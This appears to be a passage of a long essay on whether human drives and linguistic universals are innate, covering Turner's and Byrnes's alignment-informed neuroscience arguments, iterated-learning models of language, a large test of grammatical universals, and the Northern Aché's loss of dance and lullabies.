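The first three steps are hard to dispute. People can learn to want money because it buys food, but such a chain has to start with a want that wasn't learned. Tooby and colleagues add that it can't start from a single all-purpose want, because choosing food and choosing friends require different standards, such as flavour and kindness. They also doubt that children simply copy their wants from adults, since children refuse foods that their parents urge on them, and adolescents in religious schools often want sex despite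 what they are taught. These arguments don't establish how many wants are unlearned. Tooby and colleagues expect the number to be large, but they say the debate should be about how large it is.

The last step depends on what counts as a concept. In their snake example, one part of the system tags anything that looks and moves like a snake, another tracks how far away it is, and a third makes being close to it unpleasant. They call the tagging part a snake concept, though a "skeletally specified" one. They would even apply the word to a switch in the brain that has a day setting and a night setting and only regulates sleep. A person can't use such a switch to think about tomorrow night. In the terms used so far, the switch is a detector, and the snake system is a detector joined to a drive.

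Tooby and colleagues themselves expect natural selection to have economised. Their term is "minimal sufficient specification", the cheapest machinery that will pick out the right objects by some feature they reliably have. For sexual attraction, a single cue that separates males from females might in principle be enough to get started, together with a setting for which sex to prefer. Experience could then build up a much richer idea of each sex. (They think that actual attraction relies on more inherited criteria than this.)

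Their position on snakes, then, is close to the one the monkey experiments support. It is more controversial for wants whose objects have no characteristic look, such as a sexual rival or a person who takes without contributing. They argue that if natural selection produced jealousy, it must also have produced some way of identifying a rival.

### Turner's argument from inaccessibility

Alex Turner, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, argued in 2022 that genes can't identify most of the concepts a brain learns. His first example was a neural network that engineers want to value trees. The network will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can tell beforehand which of its circuits will hold the concept or in what form. The engineers therefore can't write a program in advance that reads the network's estimate of how many trees there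 are.

Turner thinks natural selection faced the same difficulty with brains. He assumes that the cortex, where people probably form most of their concepts, starts out with more or less random connections. If so, genes can't wire a person's idea of death to fear, because the idea develops in an unpredictable place. Even the general area that handles language varies from one person to another.

He accepts that genes influence every concept, since they help build the whole brain, but he claims they can't specify a circuit that is active when a person thinks about death and inactive otherwise. He says the same about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner, being scammed and another person's higher status. Several of these are also among the motives that Tooby and colleagues consider inherited, so the two positions conflict.

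Turner makes an exception for direct sensory signals. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to those cells and connect its output to reward. Research on chicks and newborns points to detectors of this sort.

He sets out three possibilities and argues that at least one of them must be true:

- It is possible to locate learned concepts in a trained system, and natural selection found a way to do it.
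- Natural selection found a way that engineers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly pick out most of the thoughts and concepts that matter in human life.

Turner favours the last. One objection is that concepts might form in similar relative positions in everyone. The brain would learn edges in one place, shapes in a neighbouring one and people somewhere beyond that, so a genetically specified circuit could connect to the usual location. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place, yet they care about others as much as anyone does. This is a good argument against a single circuit that relies on position, but it is weaker against several circuits together, because a blind child might come to care about people through one that starts from voices or touch.

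Turner also gave probabilities, which were personal estimates not based on measurement. He first gave a chance of less than 4% that natural selection had found some other workaround, such as a circuit that detects thoughts about people. After a discussion with Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. Lehrman had objected that calling a chick's pecking innate stops people from investigating how it develops, when researchers could trace it to movements the embryo makes in the egg. That warning is sound, but it is little evidence of what genes can or can't specify.

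### Ways around the problem

Turner's critics mostly accept that genes do not specify where the brain will store the concept of death, but they suggest ways a drive could still become attached to a learned concept.

In Jacob Cannell's proposal, which he calls proxy matching, a simple innate circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the target and trains a learned circuit that gradually takes over. The innate circuit only has to identify the target roughly, and only during an early phase. Imprinting works this way, since a chick starts with crude attractions and ends up following one particular hen. Cannell proposes two rounds for jealousy. Innate cues first direct a person's desire toward someone in particular, and then smiles, touches and glances indicate the desired person's interest in someone else.

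A computer model had already shown that a cue can teach a concept it doesn't resemble. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman studied how infants might learn to recognise hands and to tell where other people are looking. Both are difficult to learn from images alone, because hands take many shapes and the signs of gaze are slight. The researchers gave their program unlabelled videos of natural scenes and a built-in detector for what they called mover events, in which a moving object touches a still one, which then moves or changes.

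1. Hands cause many of the mover events in ordinary scenes, so the program collected images of whatever had done the moving.
2. From these images it learned what hands look like. It also learned where they usually are in relation to the rest of the body, which helped it to find hands in unfamiliar positions.
3. People tend to look at a thing as they take hold of it. At each mover event, the program therefore treated the direction from the person's face to the object as the direction of gaze, and learned how faces look when they point that way.

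The program learned to detect hands and gaze in complex scenes, and it learned better from mover events than from the other cues the researchers tried. The built-in detector contains no description of a hand or an eye. This is strong evidence that very little innate structure can lead a learner to a specific category, although it doesn't prove that infants learn this way. The example is also limited to things that can be seen, and the program could recognise a hand without being able to reason about one.

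Turner accepts examples like imprinting because, he says, they rely on things the senses detect directly, so the problem doesn't arise. For abstract concepts, he asks what the cue could be. A cue for being cheated, for example, would have to accompany cheating reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. He considered candidates such as bodily signs of anger and found them implausible. Cannell attempts to meet this sort of challenge in his account of jealousy, but he offers only a sketch.

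Another critic proposed that genes could identify a concept by examples. If a genome somehow encoded ten pictures of trees, a mature brain could find the cell that responded most strongly to all of them. For death, a few conditions could replace the pictures: it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Two people's ideas of death would both satisfy these conditions even if only one included ghosts. Genes would only need to distinguish death from the other concepts in the same mind, without defining it exactly.

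Turner grants that this could work in principle. But illness and unconsciousness are also learned concepts, and their locations in the brain are no more predictable than that of death, so the same difficulty applies to them. Another participant pointed out that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. People may fear death because it would end everything else they want. They would also hate to see an arm turn into a balloon animal, though natural selection can't have prepared them for that. The critic conceded that the fear of death might be derived from other fears in this way. This seems the better explanation because it doesn't require an inherited circuit for death.

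Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that Turner overlooks how much had evolved before the cortex. Organisms without nerve cells already find food, avoid danger and reproduce, and they must have genetically specified control circuits for doing so. On Kulveit's account, the cortex received signals from the older circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and learned to predict them, so natural selection never had to locate concepts in the cortex to attach goals to. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon makes the body begin to prepare for fight or flight, so the learned idea is already connected to a genetically specified signal.

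Turner agreed that he should have said more about these older circuits, but he asked how anyone could know that genes reach abstract ideas through them. Kulveit's account explains how hunger might come to direct a person towards bakeries, but is less clear on how the mere thought of an armed stranger sets off the bodily response.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Ngo remarked that people may differ over whether to call the same thing direct or roundabout. Turner's example is the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. He thinks people reliably develop them because edges help make sense of any scene, and artificial vision networks develop similar detectors without being given them. He therefore doesn't count the cells as directly specified by genes. Some concepts might become universal in the same way. Everyone encounters night, death and other people, and a general learner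 might form much the same concepts of them anywhere.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, describes in more detail how a drive could become linked to a learned concept. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections that change as the person learns. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that genes specify in detail. It supplies the innate drives and so acts as a reward function, the rule that determines which outcomes count as good or bad for a learning system.

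On this view, everything a person knows forms an enormous unlabeled structure. A certain pattern of activity in her cortex means that someone has just insulted her. The Steering Subsystem cannot interpret that pattern, yet it must produce the right reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's solution relies on the Steering Subsystem having crude senses of its own. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, does simple calculations on signals from the eyes, enough to detect certain arrangements of blobs and kinds of movement. It might react to a centipede as if it were a spider, and miss a spider that kept still. The solution also requires what he calls short-term predictors, groups of cells in places such as the amygdala that learn to use activity in the cortex to predict a signal from the Steering Subsystem. A fear of spiders could then develop in four steps.

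1. A spider runs across the floor. The brainstem detects the movement and produces a state of alarm.
2. It also turns the person's eyes and attention to the spot. She stops daydreaming, and the activity in her cortex now represents the spider.
3. A predictor receives this activity as its input and the brainstem's alarm as the correct answer. It adjusts its connections so that similar activity will make it respond in future.
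4. A week later, somebody tells her that there is a spider behind her. Her crude senses detect nothing, but her concept of a spider becomes active, the predictor responds, and its output sets off the alarm.

Genes specify the detector and the line from the predictor to the brainstem, both of which have fixed positions. They don't need to specify where the concept of a spider will form, because the predictor finds the concept by its correlation with the alarm. The child's encounters supply the examples that Turner's critic wanted the genome to encode. If this is right, a drive can become attached to the same concept in nearly everyone, even though each person has to learn it.

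The same method could produce a reaction to something that has no characteristic look. Many young children are frightened when an adult they don't know comes close. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit makes the child afraid whenever its crude senses detect an adult, unless the predictors predict comfort. At the first meeting they don't, so the child is scared. If the visitor stays and plays, the fear wears off and the predictors learn to predict a pleasant time with this person, so the circuit doesn't trigger fear at the next meeting. The child behaves as if she had inherited the concept of a stranger, but in this account she has only a detector for adults and a memory of who has been nice. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and doesn't insist that it is how children work.

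One reader objected that such learning wouldn't be selective enough. If a spider lands on someone's exercise bike in a dark basement, she should come to fear exercise bikes too. Byrnes agrees that she does, but only very slightly. A single incident makes the bike, the basement and the dim light weak signs of danger, and later encounters with bikes without spiders cancel the effect. Her fear of bikes would become noticeable if she came across five spiders on five bikes in different places.

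Byrnes's account has a harder time explaining why Cook and Mineka's monkeys never learned to fear flowers. If a predictor linked alarm to whatever the animal was attending to, they should have learned this fear, since the experiment with food suggests that they attended to flowers well enough. The account would need a further inherited bias that makes some kinds of object easier to connect with fear than others. It allows for such a bias, but its general mechanism doesn't supply one.

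### When a friend looks at you

Other people's feelings are a harder case because no simple detector in the brainstem could recognise that someone is pleased with you. Byrnes proposes that the brain uses a person's concepts of her own feelings to read other people's feelings. Suppose Maya's friend looks up from a book, meets her eye and smiles. For Maya's brain to read the smile this way, two things must have happened earlier in her life.

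1. Maya has formed a concept of pleasure from her own experience of it. A predictor has learned that this concept goes with the pleasure signal in her brainstem. The predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body, when her concept and the signal match.
2. Maya has learned that pleasure goes with smiling, for instance by noticing that she smiles when she is pleased.

The rest takes a fraction of a second.

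3. Her friend's glance activates an innate detector for eye contact. This triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which draws Maya's attention to her friend and briefly away from her own body.
4. Her concept of pleasure no longer has to match how she feels herself, so the sight of the smile can activate it. The predictor responds. It isn't learning at this moment, so the mismatch with her own state doesn't weaken the connection.
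5. A gate lets the predictor's signal through only during the reflex. In the Steering Subsystem, a signal that arrives by this route stands for somebody else's pleasure.
6. A further signal marks the other person as friend or enemy. Because this is a friend, her pleasure is rewarding to Maya. An enemy's pleasure would be unpleasant, and an enemy's misery would be rewarding.

The reaction also grows with how much seems to be at stake, so a smile from Maya's boss might affect her more than one from a neighbour. Other social instincts would have to determine who counts as a friend. For example, Byrnes mentions that people may move towards the friendly end of the scale when good things happen around them.

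When someone makes eye contact with Maya, that person is almost certainly thinking about her, so the circuit is especially active when others are pleased or displeased with Maya herself. Byrnes suggests that she will come to want people to think well of her, and that the same circuit can produce both compassion and a wish for admiration. Blind people could develop these drives too, because voices and touch would also set off the reflex. Genes don't have to specify a concept of admiration, or even of another person's pleasure.

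The proposal implies that social instincts could respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, a consequence many evolutionary psychologists would resist. The Steering Subsystem can use a signal for pleasure or fear, but not the information that a friend is looking at a saxophone. So inherited jealousy could not contain the thought that a partner is being unfaithful. Learning would have to attach the jealousy to that thought, with the help of some simpler signal.

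### What researchers have tested

Experiments on rodents provide good evidence for separate, genetically specified circuits for drives. When an animal is undernourished, one group of cells in the hypothalamus produces hunger, makes food rewarding, and reduces growth and fertility. According to *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, other groups of cells there control innate social reactions. Crude innate detectors are also well established, at least in chicks.

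Turner and Byrnes both assume that the cortex learns everything from scratch, which is less secure. Byrnes allows that regions start with different general layouts, so that one suits sound and another sight. If Spelke and Carey are right about core systems, and if the one for objects has a fixed place in the brain, genes could connect a drive to at least a few concepts in the ordinary sense. The chicks' success with hidden objects is some evidence for this view, although a bird's brain is built differently from a mammal's. Turner notes that his conclusion could still hold if the assumption were false, but he would then have to show that each concept is inaccessible to the genome.

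Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account. He regards the crude senses and the predictors as firmly established, and is fairly confident about how attention controls what the predictors learn. He calls the circuit for compassion speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the cells that produce the social attention reflex. He guesses that they are in the hypothalamus, and proposes searching for them by first finding the innate face detector and then examining each group of cells it sends signals to.

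Some animal behaviour is consistent with the compassion circuit but is only weak evidence for it. Rats will free another rat from a restraint, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. As Byrnes points out, this needn't involve reading the other rat's feelings. A freed rat might squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding, and a simple detector for that squeak would be enough to explain the behaviour.

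Byrnes's case that the wish for admiration is innate depends mostly on everyday observation. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he says that children crave admiration from a very early age, even when they gain nothing else from it. He also says he would be more excited to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. But people might learn to value a film star's opinion by living in a society that admires film stars. Byrnes also notes that the wish varies a lot between people and seems to be absent in some psychopaths, whereas nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. He takes this as a sign of an innate drive, but upbringing could produce such variation too, and finding out how heritable values are requires studies of twins and families.

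Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the division into learning and steering and says it should be useful for designing AI systems, but its endorsement isn't evidence about brains. Experiments could provide some, because the account makes testable predictions. One is that people who are hard to arouse, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should want admiration more strongly, relative to their compassion, than other people do. A passing stranger would barely trigger their social attention reflex, but someone who looked straight at them still would. Byrnes says he hasn't checked whether this prediction is true.

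## How can a weak bias become a universal?

Natural selection seems to have given people mainly crude detectors, drives and learning biases, many of them slight. But people learn language from others who learned it in the same way, so over many generations a bias too small to notice in any one learner can sometimes shape how a whole society speaks. Genes may therefore not have to fix even a feature found in every known language, such as the ability to combine words into phrases whose meaning depends on the meanings of the words.

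### Learning from learners

In what linguists call iterated learning, a person acquires a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it the same way, so each learner's output is the next learner's input. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews two decades of research on this process.

The universal to explain here is compositionality, the property of language that lets people understand new phrases made of words they know. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", which doesn't occur in the books that Google has indexed, yet anyone who knows both words understands it. Compositionality makes language far more useful, so one might expect natural selection to have built it into the brain.

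In the late 1990s several researchers tried to produce compositional language in simulations without natural selection. Their simulated speakers started with a language that paired meanings with random strings of letters. Each learner observed some of the pairs, worked out a language from them and produced examples for the next learner. The researchers used very different learning programs, from neural networks to explicit rules of grammar, but compositional languages still emerged. Up to a point, they emerged faster when each learner observed fewer pairs.

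A language can become more regular over generations when each learner hears only part of it. Suppose a language has an arbitrary word for each of 27 moving shapes, which combine three colours, three outlines and three kinds of movement. A child who hears only 14 of the words has to make up the other 13, and the original 13 are lost. If each word instead has one part for the colour, one for the outline and one for the movement, she can work out the words she has never heard and pass on the whole language. Regularities that arise by accident therefore last longer than arbitrary words, and they accumulate. Kirby calls the limit on what each learner hears a bottleneck.

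Sceptics could reply that the programs must have been biased towards regular languages from the start, so culture only revealed what the programmers had put in. Kirby accepts that it was hard to say what biases many of these programs contained.

### Samplers and maximisers

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, avoided this problem by stating the learner's preferences as numbers. Their learners follow Bayes' rule:

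P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a language the learner might adopt, and d is what she has heard. The prior, P(h), is how strongly she favours that language before she hears anything. P(d | h) is the chance that a speaker of the language would say what she heard, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all the languages, weighted by their priors. The posterior, P(h | d), is how strongly she should favour the language afterwards.

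She still has to choose one language. A sampler adopts each language with a probability equal to its posterior probability, so if she thinks a language is 65% likely, she adopts it 65% of the time. A maximiser always adopts the most probable language.

Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner starts with a prior of 60% for A and 40% for B. Each learner hears a single signal from one speaker of the previous generation. Speakers give the signal for their own language 55% of the time and the signal for the other language by mistake 45% of the time.

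1. After a signal for A, the learner's weights are 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 for A and 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for B. The posterior for A is 0.33 / 0.51, or about 65%.
2. After a signal for B, the weights are 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for A and 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 for B. The posterior for A is 0.27 / 0.49, or about 55%.
3. A maximiser therefore chooses A whichever signal she hears. Even if the first speaker used B, everyone after her speaks A, and A is universal.
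4. A sampler chooses A 65% or 55% of the time, depending on the signal. If her teacher spoke A, she ends up with A 60.4% of the time, and if her teacher spoke B, 59.4% of the time. Within two generations the chance that a learner speaks A is almost exactly 60%, and it stays there.

Maximisers and samplers have the same bias and hear the same signals. But if many isolated societies started with these languages, all the societies of maximisers would speak A, while about 40% of learners in the sampler chains would still speak B.

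The samplers' return to 60% is no accident of the numbers. Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of samplers settle at the prior whatever the languages are like and however much each learner hears. The main step is to show that the prior reproduces itself. Suppose that in one generation the chance of speaking each language equals its prior. The next learner then hears d with probability P(d) and adopts h with probability P(h | d). Adding up over everything she might hear gives

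Σ<sub>d</sub> P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

The last step holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of h might say add up to 1. The next generation therefore has the same distribution as the one before. These generations form a Markov chain, and a standard theorem guarantees that such a chain approaches this distribution from any starting point, as long as any language can eventually be replaced by any other. If signals were never ambiguous or mistaken, this condition would fail and the first speaker's language would last for ever. When the condition holds, her influence fades, because she supplied evidence only once, whereas the prior affects every learner.

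No such simple result holds for maximisers, who don't always amplify a bias. If the signal is right 90% of the time, a signal for B gives weights of 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B, so the learner chooses B. She therefore always adopts the language that the signal indicates. Mistakes turn A into B as often as B into A, so in the long run each language has half the speakers, despite the bias towards A. In this example, maximisers make A universal only if the signal is wrong more than 40% of the time, so that the prior outweighs it.

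A bias can also take effect when the evidence is often missing. Suppose that on half of occasions speakers of A and B would say the same thing, and that on the other half the signal is right 95% of the time. A maximiser with no evidence chooses A. The table shows the share of learners who speak A in the long run.

| What the learner hears | Samplers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that is right 55% of the time | 60% | 100% |
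| A signal that is right 90% of the time | 60% | 50% |
| Nothing informative half the time, otherwise a signal that is right 95% of the time | 60% | 95% |

In the last case, the maximisers would reach the same 95% whether their prior for A was 51% or 90%, so the result depends on which language they favour and hardly at all on how strongly they favour it.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, found the same pattern in a model of regular and irregular word forms. They gave some learners a fairly strong preference for regular languages and others a preference so small that all languages started out almost equally probable. Both groups ended up with the same distribution of languages, and these languages were far more regular than the prior alone would suggest. But the fewer examples each learner heard, the more regular the languages became.

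It is uncertain whether people learn more like samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish note that people in learning experiments often match their choices to the probabilities, as a sampler does. But maximisers pass a language on more faithfully, and Smith and Kirby (2008), in *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, argue that selection should favour them when people need to speak alike. Real populations also contain people with different biases. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites a model in which the strongest biases in a mixed chain had the most influence on the outcome, so a language need not reflect what the average speaker prefers.

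The results still undermine the common inference that a universal without exceptions reflects a strict rule in the mind. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that such a universal may come from a weak bias. A strong bias may also leave little trace, as Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* after comparing models with experiments on adults.

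A prior also doesn't have to be innate. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, including limited memory and what the learner already knows about other subjects. The mathematics shows how a prior affects a culture, but not where the prior came from.

### Why natural selection may leave biases weak

If a universal rule of language helps people communicate, one might expect evolution to make it innate. Bill Thompson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith tested this idea in 2016 with a model in which both languages and genes evolve.

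As in the example above, there are two types of language. Each person's prior depends on many genes, perhaps 100, and the strength of the bias towards the first type is the share of those genes that favour it. People learn their language from the previous generation. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* explains that people have more children when their language matches that of more people around them. Children inherit their parents' genes, with occasional mutations.

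The researchers ran the model from two opposite starting points. In one, everybody was born able to learn only the first type of language. In the other, nobody had an innate preference, but slightly more people happened to speak the first type. In both cases, nearly everyone ended up speaking the first type, with only the weakest possible innate preference for it. When the researchers removed culture, so that genes alone determined each person's language, strong innate constraints evolved.

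Kirby explains the result by arguing that natural selection can favour even a slight genetic preference, because culture amplifies it enough to affect which language people speak. But people with a strong preference for the common language speak it no more reliably than people with a slight one, so they have no more children. Mutations then weaken the strong preference, because most random changes to a set of genes that all favour the same language will reduce it. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* had already suggested in 2007 that genes for the strength of a bias could drift in this way.

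Thompson and his colleagues conclude that weak biases should be the default assumption "wherever culture is involved" (abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Culture shapes the evolution of cognition*, 2016). The simple version of the model cannot support so broad a conclusion, because in it people benefit only from matching their neighbours. Someone who avoids a venomous snake benefits even if nobody else does, so selection could favour a strong inborn fear. That selection would be weaker if children reliably learned the fear from their elders, as Cook and Mineka's monkeys did from films, because an inborn fear would then add little.

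The argument also depends on amplification. If people were samplers, those with a stronger preference for the common language would learn it more reliably, and selection would keep strengthening the preference. The model therefore gives a good reason not to assume that a language universal is a hard innate constraint, but it doesn't prove that no such constraints evolved.

### Chains of people

Mónica Tamariz and Kirby looked for amplification in the laboratory with a chain of drawings. The first participant copied an abstract drawing, the next copied that copy, and so on. In one version, the drawing stayed in view while the participant copied it. In the other, the experimenters took it away as soon as the participant began to draw.

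The drawings changed in both versions, and those from different chains became less alike. The researchers measured complexity by scanning the drawings and compressing the image files with several programs, since simpler pictures compress to smaller files. The compressed files became steadily smaller from one generation to the next when participants drew from memory, but not when the drawing stayed in view.

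Copying errors alone would have affected both versions, so the simplification must come from having to remember the drawing. Kirby points out that the bias may be too small to detect in any single copy. The experiment is good evidence that chains of people can amplify a weak bias, but a preference for simplicity is very general, and a limited memory would produce it in almost any task.

A similar experiment concerns an actual universal. In languages with only three colour terms, one term usually covers light colours, another dark colours and the third reddish ones. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports that when participants learned made-up colour terms from one another in chains, the terms came to resemble the systems found in the world's languages. This didn't require participants to agree on a system or have a reason to prefer one. However,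 they already knew their own language's colour words, which may have influenced what they found easy to learn.

### Universal grammar and its critics

Noam Chomsky and the linguists who followed him instead attributed the universals of language to universal grammar, an inherited system specifically for acquiring language. In their view, its constraints determine what a human language can be. One proposed constraint concerns how phrases are built. Every phrase has a head, its most important word, and may have a complement that goes with the head. In the English phrase "in Tokyo", the head is "in" and the complement is "Tokyo".

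In 2009 Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson attacked this approach in *The Myth of Language Universals*. They argued that languages are too diverse for grammar to have absolute universals, and that the patterns which do recur result from many constraints acting together. Several generative linguists, as Chomsky's followers are known, replied that Evans and Levinson had looked at the wrong level. For example, a Japanese speaker says the equivalent of "Tokyo in" where an English speaker says "in Tokyo". Someone counting word orders will record a difference, but a generative linguist may see the same structure in both, a head ("in") with its complement ("Tokyo"), in a different order.

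The reply is fair, since surface differences can't refute a claim about underlying structure. But by the same reasoning, a survey of surface features can't support universal grammar either. Many generative linguists accept this and say their theory shouldn't try to explain statistical universals. The case for universal grammar must rest on close analysis of particular languages and of how children learn them.

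Iterated learning makes the dispute over exceptions less important, because a weak bias could lead to a universal with no exceptions or to one with many. Researchers still need to know which patterns are real before they try to explain them.

### A test of 191 universals

Joseph Greenberg began the systematic search for such patterns in the 1960s. Most of his universals were implicational, meaning that one feature of a language predicts another. For example, languages that normally put the verb after both subject and object nearly always have postpositions, which are like prepositions but follow the noun. Japanese fits this rule. Linguists have since proposed many more universals, often from small samples with too many languages from Europe and Asia.

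In the most thorough test so far, *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (2025), Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues started from an archive of over 2,000 proposed universals. They kept the implicational ones they could check against Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,430 languages, and split the complicated ones into simple "if X, then Y" statements, which left 191 to test. Each test used between 329 and 2,226 languages, with a median of 1,679.

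When the researchers treated every language as an independent case, the data supported 174 of the universals (91%). To deal with Galton's problem, they repeated the analysis with controls for how closely the languages are related and how near their speakers live to one another. The data then supported only 89 (47%). Nearly half of the universals supported by the first analysis were probably effects of shared history.

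Verkerk and colleagues then asked whether the paired features had also changed together over time.

1. They placed the features on 100 versions of a family tree of the world's languages, to allow for uncertainty about the tree.
2. They fitted one model in which the two features change independently, and another in which the state of one affects how quickly the other changes.
3. They accepted a universal only if the second model did much better. The threshold they chose means that the data had to be about 22,000 times more probable under that model.

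Sixty universals passed, or 31% of the original 191. The results differed greatly between types.

| Type of universal | Example | Tested | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a rarer feature implies a more common one | If nouns change form to show their role in the sentence, so do some pronouns (passed) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order: one word order implies another | If numerals follow the noun, so do adjectives (passed) | 65 | 24 (37%) |
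| Broad word order: links word order to some other part of grammar | If adjectives have the form of relative clauses, the verb tends to come between subject and object (failed) | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| Other | If a possessed noun agrees with its possessor, verbs agree with their subjects (passed) | 24 | 4 (17%) |

English shows how a hierarchical universal can hold while a language changes. Its nouns no longer distinguish subject from object, but some pronouns still do, as in "he" and "him". The universal rules out only a language that makes such distinctions on nouns but on no pronouns. Very general claims did badly when tested. For example, the data did not support Greenberg's proposal that a language with only suffixes has postpositions.

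The figure of 60 depends partly on the method. The family tree is a reconstruction, so the researchers also tried a simpler control that only recorded which family each language belongs to. Of the 89 universals that passed the first set of controls, 67 also passed this one. The 60 are not all separate facts about language, because many involve the position of prepositions and postpositions and so overlap. All of them are tendencies of varying strength. Even so, the two sets of controls make it very unlikely that the best-supported universals are accidents of history.

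### What pushes languages the same way?

In 2011 Michael Dunn and colleagues argued that links between word orders are specific to particular language families. The 2025 results count against the strong form of this view. Simon Greenhill and Russell Gray co-authored both studies. Verkerk and colleagues found that the favoured combinations of features cluster in some families but have also arisen repeatedly in unrelated ones. For the hierarchical and narrow word order universals, languages also moved into these combinations faster than out of them.

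A common origin, which might explain why fire is universal, can't explain why separate language families later changed in the same direction. Something must be acting on speakers in many places, but Verkerk and colleagues say their analysis can't identify it. There are at least four candidates.

Learning is one way a weak bias can become a universal. If children find a language easier to learn when heads always come first or always come last, each generation will nudge it towards that pattern. In 2020 Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues reported such a bias in people whose own languages don't follow the pattern, so it can't simply be a habit carried over from their native language.

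The effort of understanding speech may also influence word order. A listener who knows that heads come first can anticipate how a phrase will continue, and speakers may gradually come to favour sentences that are easy to follow, even if children could learn other orders just as well.

Communication might also help produce universals. Listeners need to know who did what to whom, while speakers want to save effort. Spanish speakers put "a" before an object that refers to a definite person, who might otherwise be mistaken for the subject, but leave it out before most other objects. These two pressures could explain why languages tend to mark some kinds of word in preference to others, as the hierarchical universals describe.

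Finally, some universals may be by-products of how words change. Prepositions often develop from verbs. A verb meaning "give" can come to mean "for", and if verbs in that language come before their objects, the new word will come before its noun too. Languages with this word order would then repeatedly acquire prepositions, even if no speaker found a consistent order easier to learn or understand.

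## What happens to a universal when nobody passes it on?

The models of language change assume that every generation has someone to learn from. If nobody passes a behaviour on, it may disappear permanently, or people who have never seen it may start doing it on their own. Researchers cannot ethically cut children off from song or language, so the evidence comes from a few historical accidents and from experiments on birds.

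### Dance and lullabies among the Northern Aché

Kim Hill, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, spent 122 months between 1977 and 2020 living with the Northern Aché of eastern Paraguay. In *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* (2025), he and Manvir Singh report that Hill never saw anyone there dance and never heard anyone sing to a baby. Singh had helped write the worldwide survey of song, which linked singing with dance and infant care, and he urged Hill to publish. The group has about 800 people, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025).

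The evidence for this absence is unusually strong for a negative finding, which matters because a visitor could easily miss a lullaby. Tarita's *This Indigenous Group Doesn't Sing to Babies or Dance* (2025) describes Hill as fluent in the language and present at births, funerals and evening campfires. He and his colleagues also spent thousands of hours tracking what women and infants did. According to Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* (2025), no other researcher has recorded lullabies or group dancing there.

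The Northern Aché do sing, but adults sing alone, except for the church singing that missionaries introduced. Men sing short wordless melodies and then improvise words, mostly about hunting. In a song from 1978 that Hill translated, Evaristo Cherygi remembers the tapirs he has shot and how well he gets on with his brother. Women sing less often and mainly about the dead, in something between melody and weeping. In another song from that year, Felipa Japegi misses the sound of her father's axe. Children sometimes copy the adults' songs when they play by themselves.

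Aché parents would presumably find lullabies as useful as other parents do, but they calm fussy babies by tickling them, pulling funny faces and talking playfully.

Singh and Hill think the Northern Aché once had dance and lullabies and lost them. The closely related Southern Aché play flutes and dance together, although they have had more outside influence and could have learned this from others. Genetic studies suggest that the Northern Aché may be related to earlier farming communities whose other descendants have dance and lullabies.

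Singh and Hill favour a series of population collapses as the reason the Northern Aché lost dance and lullabies. In a very small group, a practice that only a few people know can disappear when they die. The Northern Aché show genetic signs of repeated collapses, and Singh and Hill think they lost shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire in the same way. Another possibility is that dance and lullabies ended when the Northern Aché settled on reservations in the 20th century, as puberty ceremonies and hunting magic did. If the loss is old, many generations of parents have had crying babies and songs of their own without reinventing the lullaby, but if it happened within living memory, there has been little time to reinvent it.

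The loss of fire-making shows why a lost practice is poor evidence that nothing is inherited. A photograph in ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) shows a Northern Aché hunter blowing on a burning stick to keep it alight, because his people can no longer start a fire. They want warmth as much as anyone does and lack only the technique. In UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors*, Singh likewise says the finding doesn't refute the idea that people have evolved adaptations for dancing and for responding to lullabies. But he thinks it means cultural transmission matters much more for maintaining these behaviours than he had suspected.

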